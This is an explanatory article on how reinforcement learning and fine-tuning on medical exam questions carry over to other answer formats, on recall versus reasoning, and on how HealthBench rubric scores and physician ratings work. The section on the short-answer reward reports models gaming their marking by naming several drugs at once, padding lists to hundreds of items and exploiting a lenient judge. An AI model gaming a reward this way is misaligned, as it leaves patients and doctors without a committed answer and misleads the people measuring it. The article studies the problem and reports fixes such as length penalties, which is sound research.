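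The new runs also used 256 questions per training step, while AlphaMed used 64. AlphaMed's developers trained it with their own prompt, while the main copy was trained with one of the templates that Taveekitworachai and colleagues wrote for their tests. A model trained to answer in one narrow way may do badly when a new prompt asks for something else.

AlphaMed had not lost most of its medical knowledge. The reasoning prompt alone raised its short-answer score from 9.5% to 24.5%. Further RL on short answers raised it to 38.4%, while its score with options rose slightly to 41.7%. The RL supplied only answer keys, which could hardly have taught AlphaMed enough new facts to quadruple its score on unseen questions. It more likely taught AlphaMed to produce answers it could already have given in another form. Its short-answer score was still about 5 points below the untrained model's.

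More multiple-choice practice raised AlphaMed's short-answer score to 18.6% but cut its list score from 19.3% to 3.6%. The list score fell because fewer of AlphaMed's replies to the list prompt contained a list that the program could read. The published list lengths show that the share of such replies dropped from about three-quarters to about two-fifths. Exam training can therefore make a model worse at following instructions about answer format, though the five versions in the table show that it doesn't always.

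### How models exploited the short-answer reward

RL on short answers lowered the base model's short-answer score from 43.2% to 25.2%, because the model learned to earn reward without choosing an answer.

The reward checked only whether the answer key's words appeared somewhere in the final answer. For the pregnancy question, "nitrofurantoin, cephalexin or amoxicillin" would earn full marks for correctness, so naming several drugs is safer than committing to one. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found many such replies. In the final tests, GPT-4.1 mini rejected them, as instructed. A patient or doctor would be right to reject them too, since they leave the choice to the reader. The habit also hurt results on the list test, where single items often held several answers. Only about one reply in ten on that test contained a readable list.

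The effect on short-answer accuracy depended on the starting model. The same reward lowered it by 8 points in Qwen2.5 3B but raised it by about 9 points in OpenThinker3 and nearly 7 in m1.

List rewards had a similar weakness, because a longer list has more chances to include the right answer. After training for lists in which any position counted, four of the five other starting models wrote lists averaging more than 770 items, probably because they fell into repeating themselves. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by a penalty for length:

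penalty = 1 − λ × (number of items − 1), and never below 0

With λ at 0.1, a second item reduces the reward by a tenth. The 7B model's lists shrank to an average of 1.5 items, which made the training very close to short-answer practice, but with a penalty for padding. The trained model scored 47.2% on short answers and 37.7% on multiple choice, compared with 46.3% and 39.3% after RL on multiple choice. With a sounder reward, training without options did about as well in both formats as training with them.

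A judge model needs strict instructions to prevent the model being trained from exploiting the marking. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4.1 mini, a simpler marking prompt, the model being trained learned to earn reward with vague or grouped answers, and its accuracy on lists fell from 60.9% to 31.8%. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash and keeping the strict prompt raised the short-answer score from 30.4% to 43.2%.

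### Imitation or reward

Accuracy with answer options was about the same after SFT on multiple choice (39.6%) and after RL (39.3%). The SFT model did slightly better on short answers and much better on lists (57.7% against 40.1%), although its lists averaged 142 items, many of them repeats.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues first concluded, in September 2025, that RL carries over to other answer formats better than SFT. Their January 2026 revision, *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025), instead concludes that SFT is steadier across formats and that RL is often more brittle, depending heavily on the reward. Across the revision's 15 models, robustness to a change of answer format ranged from 35% to 100%.

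The earlier scores fit the later conclusion fairly well. SFT on multiple choice and on short answers gave good results in all three formats, while RL on short answers collapsed. The exception is SFT on lists, after which the model kept writing lists whatever the prompt asked for. It scored 1.2% on short answers because the program could seldom extract a single answer.

SFT also had an advantage unrelated to format, because the stronger model's worked answers could teach medical facts as well as a way of reasoning. The model wrote about 2,700 tokens per exam question after SFT on multiple choice, but reached the same accuracy with about 200 after RL.

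### Medical models beside their base models

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also tested existing medical models and the general models they were built from. In the table, each arrow points from the base model to the medical one.

| Medical model and prompt | With options | Short answers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, plain | 30.4% → 37.1% | 36.6% → 43.2% | 47.8% → 53.3% |
| MedGemma 4B, reasoning first | 28.1% → 30.5% | 40.2% → 42.8% | 37.4% → 49.8% |
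| m1 7B, plain | 13.4% → 39.3% | 43.2% → 39.0% | 40.0% → 50.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B, plain | 13.4% → 17.8% | 43.2% → 3.8% | 40.0% → 35.7% |

MedGemma 4B beat Gemma 3 4B by about 6.6 points both with answer options and on short answers, a transfer ratio of almost exactly 1. Under the reasoning prompt, both leads shrank to about 2.5 points but stayed nearly equal. This is good evidence that medical training in itself does not make a model depend on answer options. It is weaker evidence about exam questions in particular, because Google trained MedGemma on more than exam questions, and these results don't separate their effect from that of the other medical training.

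The size of MedGemma's lead is also uncertain, because its score when given answer options depends heavily on how the question is presented. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the 4B and 27B versions on 4,183 MedMCQA questions and 1,000 from another set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.7%, and adding worked examples lowered it by 11.9%. Shuffling the options changed the model's choice 59.1% of the time and cut accuracy by as much as 27.4 points.

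HuatuoGPT-o1's 3.8% on short answers is probably not a failure of transfer, although it looks like the worst one in the study. Taveekitworachai and colleagues describe the model as trained on multiple choice, but Chen and colleagues had trained it on questions without options, so it had practised free response. When the prompt asked for a list, the model also named the right answer for 35.7% of the same questions, so it can produce far more than 3.8% of the answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues report that on the multiple-choice test it often did not follow the required format and gave replies the scoring program couldn't read. The same problem would explain its short-answer score.

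Chen and colleagues' results are evidence that practice on free-response questions carries over to exam-style tests, since it raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average on those tests by 8.5 points. Calculating a transfer ratio would also require the model's gain on free-response questions.

The m1 developers trained their model on exam questions by having it imitate the worked answers of DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model. Compared with its base model, m1 scored 4 points lower on short answers but 10 points higher on lists. It may be able to produce the right answer to more questions but be worse at putting that answer first.

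### Training on several formats at once

If training on one format transfers unreliably, developers can train on more than one. Taveekitworachai and colleagues mixed multiple-choice questions with each of the other formats. Because this doubled the number of questions, they went through the set once instead of twice to keep the amount of training about the same.

| RL training mixture | With options | Short answers | Lists |
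|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice only | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Multiple choice and short answers | 12.8% | 32.0% | 41.2% |
| Multiple choice and lists, any position | 39.7% | 46.9% | 61.5% |
| Multiple choice and lists, ranked | 40.0% | 47.9% | 57.3% |

Adding list questions to the training raised list accuracy by 17 to 21 points without lowering accuracy in the other two formats. Adding short-answer questions lowered accuracy on questions with options to about the level of the untrained model under the plain prompt. Taveekitworachai and colleagues attribute this drop to the short-answer reward, which a model earns too rarely to learn steadily. The loophole for naming several answers may also have contributed.

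*Med-U1* (2025) extends the mixed approach by using RL on multiple-choice, free-response and calculation questions together. Its rewards are simple pass-or-fail rules, with a length penalty to discourage padding. The paper reports large gains on several medical question sets and good results on unfamiliar tasks. But because the model trained on all three formats, it's unclear how much multiple-choice practice contributed to its free-response gains.

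## Whether the training teaches reasoning or better recall

In experiments by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, multiple-choice training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on short-answer tests by about 3 points. Those tests had no options to choose from, so skill at picking among options can't explain the gain. The model may have become better at recalling facts it already stored, or at reasoning from them.

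### What each explanation predicts

Test-taking skill, recall and reasoning can all lead a model to the letter E, but they predict different results on other tests.

| What to look at | Test-taking skill | Recall of stored knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that improve most | Those with weak wrong options | Short factual questions | Long cases that combine several findings |
| Gain once the options are gone | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
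| Free-response answers the untrained model can't reach in many attempts | Stay out of reach | Mostly stay out of reach | Some come within reach |
| Judging how much a new finding matters | No better | Little better | Better |

To find out what a model can reach, researchers let it answer the same question many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

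pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, nitrofurantoin, in 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct is then 81%. If training raises the 5% to 50%, pass@1 (the chance of success in one attempt) rises tenfold, but pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) hardly changes because it was already almost 100%. Better recall therefore produces a large gain at one attempt that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. A model that had learned to work out answers it could never give before would also gain at 256 attempts. This comparison is only useful for questions without multiple-choice options, since 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time.

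### Training a model to recall facts

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL improves recall when a model answers without reasoning first. They trained three general models on factual questions without answer options and told them to answer immediately. One of the models was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the starting point for AlphaMed. A judge model scored each answer 1 or 0. They also removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training set, so the models couldn't raise their scores by learning those answers.

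| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA (includes many little-known subjects) | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA (very hard facts) | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

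SFT on the same material changed Natural Questions scores by less than 3 points, but on PopQA it came within 2 points of RL. Asking the untrained models to reason first helped less than RL did and didn't always help.

Yang and colleagues examined the Natural Questions items that each model had got wrong before training, using 128 answers they had sampled from the untrained model for each item. Reinforcement learning fixed only 6–13% of the errors where none of the sampled answers was right, about 52% where 9 to 16 were right, and about 84% where at least 65 were right.

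The pass@k results also fit the recall explanation. The model did as well with one or two attempts after RL as with 16 or 32 before it, and when both versions had 256 attempts, most of the difference was gone. RL had mainly made the model reliably give answers that it had previously given only occasionally.

The most useful training questions were those the untrained model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data. Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on equal numbers of questions from each difficulty group. The hardest group produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 70% for questions the untrained model had answered correctly 3 to 64 times and 31% for those it had answered correctly at least 65 times.

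A model may know a fact and still answer wrong in all 128 attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, all 128 will fail about 53% of the time, but the model will still occasionally succeed during training. The advantage formula used for AlphaMed gives such rare successes more weight. A single right answer in a group of eight scores about +2.65, compared with +1.29 for each of three right answers.

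RL fails when successes are too rare, which probably explains the flat SimpleQA scores. Medical exam questions seem easy enough for RL to work, since Qwen2.5 7B answered 43% of Taveekitworachai and colleagues' short-answer questions correctly before the training. But a multiple-choice reward is a noisier signal of recall than the reward Yang and colleagues used, because it also rewards lucky guesses.

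Some apparent gains in recall can also come from better-worded answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used RL to train OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on TriviaQA, letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 63.6% when answers had to match the key exactly, but only from 60.1% to 70.0% when another model first extracted the answer from the reply. So about 17 of the 27 points came from putting the answer in the expected form, much like the layout gains in medical exam training. Yang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem with a judge that accepts different wordings. In a check of 200 replies, it never accepted an answer that human markers had rejected.

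### When written reasoning helps a model remember

Ma and Hewitt also read the reasoning their model wrote. After training, it averaged 107 tokens, up from 94, but didn't look any deeper. In many of the newly correct cases, the right answer just appeared earlier. This kind of reasoning may be a form of recall.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how many facts models store and how many of those they can recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted one as stored if a model could usually complete it when shown the preceding text. For a fact to count as known, the model also had to correctly answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for it in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they couldn't recall 25–33%. Across the 13 models tested, reasoning recovered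 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known.

The models answered reversed questions correctly less often than direct ones, but picked the right answer from a list of options equally often for both. A model can therefore store a fact and fail to produce it, yet still recognise it in a list. This supports the idea that recognition partly explains the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended performance in medicine.

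*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why reasoning helps models answer factual questions. It compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off, which holds their stored knowledge constant. Reasoning raised accuracy on a single attempt, and it still raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 100 attempts. For Qwen3 32B on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, that chance (pass@k) nearly doubled when many attempts were allowed. About 90% of those questions ask for a single fact, and reasoning helped no more on the few that need several steps.

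Two experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest what the reasoning was doing.

- Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On the SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, against about 28% with the real reasoning. The extra computing steps seem to help even when the text means nothing.
- They also extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This helped more than filler of a similar length. In one case, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the earlier ones.

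Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

These results complicate the question of whether RL lets a model reach answers it could not reach before. According to Gekhman and colleagues, earlier studies in mathematics and programming usually found that RL helped when a model had a few attempts at a problem but not when it had many. Yang and colleagues found much the same for facts, but they had excluded reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning lets a model reach some answers it otherwise could not. RL that teaches a model to write before it answers could therefore let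 it recall more than it can when it answers instantly. A prompt that asks for reasoning might do the same without training.

### Sorting medical questions by what they demand

None of those experiments used medical exams. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted medical questions into those that test reasoning and those that test knowledge, then measured how different kinds of training affected performance on each. To sort the questions, they trained a small language model on MedXpertQA, where experts had already labelled each question as one kind or the other. On 100 held-out questions, this classifier matched the original labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert working separately matched them 79% of the time. Across 11 question sets, the classifier labelled only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy.

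One knowledge-heavy question asks which element causes a certain poisoning in livestock. A reasoning-heavy question describes a mechanic who became breathless while repairing a tractor and is sweating and wheezing, with constricted pupils, and asks for the best treatment.

Thapa and colleagues first used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B on worked medical answers from DeepSeek R1. They then collected 7,627 hard reasoning questions from existing medical exam sets, counting a question as hard if neither of two small models answered it correctly more than half the time. For comparison, they built equally large sets of hard knowledge questions and of hard questions of any kind. They used each set both as extra worked examples for SFT and as questions for RL after SFT.

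| Extra training | Knowledge-heavy questions | Reasoning-heavy questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| SFT on hard knowledge questions | 60.1% (−0.4) | 47.1% (0.0) |
| SFT on hard reasoning questions | 60.5% (0.0) | 49.1% (+2.0) |
| SFT on a random hard set | 60.0% (−0.5) | 47.9% (+0.8) |
| RL on hard knowledge questions | 62.7% (+2.2) | 48.7% (+1.6) |
| RL on hard reasoning questions | 63.6% (+3.1) | 49.0% (+1.9) |
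| RL on a random hard set | 62.6% (+2.1) | 48.9% (+1.8) |

SFT on reasoning questions helped only with reasoning questions. RL helped with both kinds, and it helped more with knowledge questions whichever kind it was trained on. RL on reasoning questions raised accuracy by 3.1 points on knowledge questions and 1.9 points on reasoning questions. If RL mainly taught reasoning, the larger gain should have been on the reasoning questions. Thapa and colleagues suggest that RL teaches a model to drop irrelevant or mistaken lines of thought, which would help with knowledge questions too.

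The differences between the three RL sets are too small to rank them with any confidence, because each score has a margin of error of about 1 point for knowledge and 1.5 for reasoning.

Errors by the classifier probably don't explain the pattern. On 100 questions from the other sets, it agreed with a medical expert 85% of the time. If 15% of each group belongs in the other, the true gains k and r from RL on reasoning questions satisfy

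0.85k + 0.15r = 3.1 and 0.15k + 0.85r = 1.9

which gives about 3.4 points for knowledge and 1.6 for reasoning. Mislabelling blurs the two groups together, so the real difference would be slightly larger than the measured one.

A bigger problem is that the labels may not separate reasoning from recall. The mechanic's symptoms are the textbook signs of insecticide poisoning, so a model that has memorized this pattern can name the antidote without weighing the evidence. An experienced doctor might do the same. Much of what looks like reasoning in medicine may be recall of the right pattern, and the rest still depends on knowing facts. Question length alone predicts the experts' labels 72% of the time, so the classifier may also be responding partly to long case descriptions. Thapa and colleagues tested on exam-style question sets, so their results can't separate recall from test-taking skill.

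SFT improved scores on the reasoning questions more than any of the RL runs did. When prompted to reason step by step, the untrained model scored 56.9% on knowledge questions and 40.7% on reasoning questions. SFT added 3.6 points on knowledge and 6.4 on reasoning. A copy trained with RL alone gained fewer than 3 points on each.

### Recovering from a wrong first guess

Thapa and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on stored facts. They started the model's reply with a wrong answer and a statement of uncertainty, then let the model continue. The model should recover if it uses the evidence, but not if it picks an answer early and then justifies it.

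HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, the medical model by Chen and colleagues, was less accurate when it started from a wrong answer. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), its accuracy fell from 51.9% to 32.6% in that case. After further reinforcement learning (RL), it fell only from 52.9% to 45.2%. RL raised ordinary accuracy by just one point but made the model much better at abandoning a wrong answer.

That benefit didn't appear in Thapa and colleagues' own training. The wrong start cut their Llama model's accuracy from 56.1% to 45.3% before RL and from 58.8% to 47.2% after RL on reasoning questions, a loss of about a fifth both times. SFT worked much better when a quarter of the worked examples began with a wrong guess and then corrected it, and that model's accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 53.8%. Imitation can therefore teach a model to recover from a mistake, which RL on exam answers doesn't reliably do.

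### Scoring the reasoning step by step

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) instead scores the text a model writes before it answers. GPT-4o splits this text into steps, and each step gets two checks.

For the knowledge index, GPT-4o compares the medical claim in each step with passages from medical textbooks.

knowledge index = steps that agree with the textbooks ÷ all steps

Information gain measures how much each step helps towards the right answer. The researchers give an untrained copy of Qwen2.5 7B the question and the steps so far, and record the probability it assigns to the correct answer. They convert this to perplexity, which rises as the probability falls. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability.

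information gain = average over all steps of (perplexity before the step − perplexity after it)

Here is an invented example for the pregnancy question, treating "nitrofurantoin" as a single token.

| Step | Probability of the right answer | Perplexity | Gain from the step | Agrees with textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.20 | 5.00 | | |
| 1. Doctors avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy | 0.40 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Yes |
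| 2. Nitrofurantoin is the best drug for kidney infections | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 | No |
| 3. Urinary infections can cause burning | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0 | Yes |

Step 2 is false, because nitrofurantoin works poorly in the kidneys, but it still points towards the right drug. The knowledge index is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, and the information gain is 3.75 ÷ 3 = 1.25.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B on the medical data that Chen and colleagues published, using either SFT or RL. The RL questions have no answer options.

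| Measure | Untrained model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge index | 49.7 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| Information gain | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The paper concludes that RL improved both knowledge and reasoning, while SFT added more knowledge but harmed reasoning. Its averages are sometimes inconsistent, though. It gives RL's increase in the knowledge index as 10.5 points in one passage and 12.4 in another, and it reports 49.8% accuracy for both the SFT and RL models but also a 4.6-point lead for SFT. The direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than their size.

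The finding about SFT also depends on how the formula works. When the gains are added up, every perplexity except the first and last cancels out, which leaves

information gain = (perplexity at the start − perplexity at the end) ÷ number of steps

The model in the example would have scored half as much if it had spread the same argument over six steps. SFT teaches a model to copy long worked answers, and the paper attributes the drop in score to redundant steps. SFT may therefore have made the reasoning longer without making it worse, which would fit Thapa and colleagues' finding that SFT raised accuracy on reasoning-heavy questions.

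RL's effect on the knowledge index is easier to interpret, since answer keys can add few new facts. In one of the paper's examples, a patient loses hearing after chemotherapy. The SFT model attributes this to the wrong drug and misdescribes how that drug works, while a copy also trained with RL names the right one. The researchers think RL steers a model away from reasoning that contains errors. Yang and colleagues similarly found that, for single facts, RL made the model's rarer correct answers more likely.

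General reasoning skill didn't carry over well to medicine. A version of the model that had already learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning, most of it about mathematics and code, averaged 38.1% on the medical tests after the same medical SFT, against 52.8% for the ordinary version. Across the medical tests, accuracy also followed the knowledge index more closely than information gain, although this comparison is based on a few copies of one 7-billion-parameter model.

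### Changing a judgement when new evidence arrives

Exam questions give the model all the findings at once, whereas doctors usually get them one at a time and have to decide how much each should change their minds. Medical educators assess this skill with script concordance tests, which *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes. Each item gives a short case and a hypothesis, then adds one piece of information. The examinee rates on a scale how the new information affects the hypothesis, and the rating is scored against the answers of an expert panel.

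Suppose the hypothesis is that the pregnant woman's infection is confined to her bladder, and the new information is that she has a temperature of 38.5°C and pain over one kidney. The scale runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). If seven of ten experts choose −2 and three choose −1, the usual scoring gives one mark for −2, three-sevenths of a mark for −1 and nothing for any other answer.

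Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues collected 750 of these items and compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). In an early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, o1-preview scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o's 63.6%, even though OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length and it usually did better on medical tests.

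The version published in 2025 covers ten models, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model, came first with 67.8%. GPT-4o followed with 63.9%, ahead of the reasoning models o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%). The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. Reasoning models also chose the ends of the scale too often.

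About 30% of the items add irrelevant information. The Gateway, which interviewed McCoy, reports in *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* that clinicians generally ignored this information, but the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. Exam training gives models little practice at ignoring such information. The pregnancy item also contains an irrelevant detail, the cranberry extract, but exam training doesn't reward the model for pointing that out.

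These scores don't isolate the effect of RL, because GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in other ways too. The best model was also a reasoning model. A model loses marks for choosing +2 where the experts chose +1, even though it moved in the right direction, so some of the shortfall may reflect how the models use the scale. Treating irrelevant findings as evidence is a more serious mistake. A more recent study, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves* (2026), also reports that models have trouble revising judgements.

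Other tests favour reasoning models. In a study of 29 clinical cases quoted by Science-Based Medicine, models built for reasoning outperformed the others. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports a study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks. On 143 difficult published cases, o1 listed the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Naming a disease from a full description relies heavily on stored patterns of illness, which RL seems able to bring out. In a script concordance item, by contrast, the diagnosis is given and the test-taker judges only how much one more finding should count.

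## How rubric scores and physician ratings work, and how reliable they are

A reply to the pregnant woman's message can't be marked with an answer key. Physicians can rate such replies one by one, but that is slow and expensive. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians instead wrote a rubric for each conversation in advance, and a judge model grades replies against it. Many studies of medical models now report HealthBench scores, so readers need to know how those scores are produced and how much they can change when the model being tested stays the same.

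### From a reply to a score

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or health professional, and the model under test writes the next reply. The set includes 48,562 criteria for marking these replies.

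Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergency referrals, asking for missing context, responding under uncertainty, health data tasks, global health, matching language to the reader's expertise, and choosing the right level of detail. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces one of the conversations, in which an emergency physician who sees about 15 in-hospital cardiac arrests a month asks for the latest guidance on chest compression depth, drug timing and choice of breathing tube. Ten criteria apply to the reply.

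Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The judge model reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, then decides whether the reply meets it. There is no partial credit. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, describe the calculation that follows:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Here is an invented rubric for the pregnant woman's message, applied to two replies. Both replies recommend nitrofurantoin and a urine test without asking about fever or back pain. Reply 1 also says ciprofloxacin would work just as well.

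| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic suitable for this stage of pregnancy | +7 | Met | Met |
| Asks about fever and back pain | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Advises a urine test | +3 | Met | Met |
| Presents ciprofloxacin as a good choice | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 2 ÷ 15 = 13% | 10 ÷ 15 = 67% |

Reply 1 loses more than half of the available points for one unsafe sentence. Negative points don't count towards the divisor, so a reply that only recommended ciprofloxacin would score −8 ÷ 15, or −53%. OpenAI averages the scores over all conversations and reports an average below zero as zero, so a weak model can improve while its reported score stays at zero.

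OpenAI also publishes two smaller versions of the test. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were difficult for the models of early 2025. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 general criteria, and at least two physicians had to agree that a criterion suited the conversation. OpenAI reports very different scores for GPT-4o on the three versions: 32.0 on the full test, 0.0 on Hard and 88.7 on Consensus.

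### How often the judge and the physicians agree

The official judge is GPT-4.1. OpenAI checked it by having physicians decide whether replies met particular criteria and comparing their verdicts with the model's. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the physicians' verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply.

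GPT-4.1's verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The equal weighting matters because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. When OpenAI compared individual physicians with one another in the same way, their macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as another physician would.

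Physicians don't agree with each other especially well, though. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, most of which only two physicians had marked. Two people who each answered "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. The physicians' disagreement was about a third lower than that, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.36 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

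Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts (81.8%) came from the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as how leniently they mark, for 2.4%. Borgohain and Mariathas could trace little of the case variation to anything they could measure, but missing information was one factor. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

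This kind of disagreement, where one physician would pass a borderline reply and another would fail it, has a limited effect on an average score because it mostly cancels out over thousands of conversations. An error that the judge makes in the same direction every time doesn't cancel out. OpenAI's check also covers only the 34 Consensus criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

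Dixit and Hosseini measured kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 between judge models marking a later OpenAI test, much higher than the 0.36 between physicians. The comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of criteria differ, and high agreement between judge models doesn't show that they mark as physicians would.

### Physicians as raters

Physicians can also rate whole replies without a rubric. The *Peer Review File* of a paper in *Nature Medicine* shows why researchers sometimes have to go back to this method. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues had compared general chatbots with AI tools made for clinicians, using HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the judge. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the test, the judge and one of the best-scoring models. The reviewer argued that such a set-up favours a model whose style resembles the judge's, even if no test data has leaked.

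The researchers responded by replacing GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three AI judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and by adding a test that no AI company had designed. The test used 100 real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked a chatbot. Twelve physicians rated six systems' replies from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each reply. Each reply received three sets of ratings, for a total of 1,800.

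The three general chatbots averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, and the other three systems between 3.17 and 3.27. The physicians' rankings of the six systems agreed fairly strongly, with a Kendall's W of 0.651 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.62 between any two physicians' rankings.

Physicians agree more easily on which system is better overall than on the quality of a single reply. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of medical AI in which clinicians' ratings of individual replies had an intraclass correlation of only 0.43, a measure that is 1 when raters give identical marks. Physician ratings are therefore better for ranking systems over many replies than for judging a single reply. It is also hard to tell what a difference of 0.3 points on a four-point scale would mean for patients.

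### What physicians' own replies scored

OpenAI asked physicians to write both rubrics and replies for HealthBench conversations. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored lowest in the comparison. Those who could edit replies from September 2024 models improved on them. By April 2025, unedited replies from OpenAI's newer models scored higher than the physicians' replies.

OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer medical questions with long chat messages. A reply earns points for stating what the rubric's writers thought of, so a physician who gives one sound instruction and arranges an appointment will miss many points. The physicians' low scores therefore don't show that their advice was bad.

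Physicians had better conditions on HealthBench Professional, a harder test for clinicians. Each answered within their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. Their replies averaged 43.7 points out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model at the time, scored 48.1.

If specialists working without time pressure reach only 43.7, a score of 100 can't represent ordinary good practice. Some criteria must require details that a competent specialist would leave out, and others must reflect views that many specialists don't share. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models under the same conditions. A rise from 25 to 35 doesn't show what share of the gap to a doctor's performance a model has closed.

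### How OpenAI built HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. It contains 525 conversations about patient care, medical writing and research that physicians held with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. OpenAI chose them from 15,079 candidates, according to the benchmark's abstract on Wizwand. Conversations that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models are about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool. In about a third of the selected conversations, the physician was deliberately trying to make the model fail. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases.

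HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria, about two per conversation, so the verdict on a single criterion can decide half or all of a conversation's score. By comparison, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, counted an average of 11.45 criteria per conversation in a sample of 500 from HealthBench.

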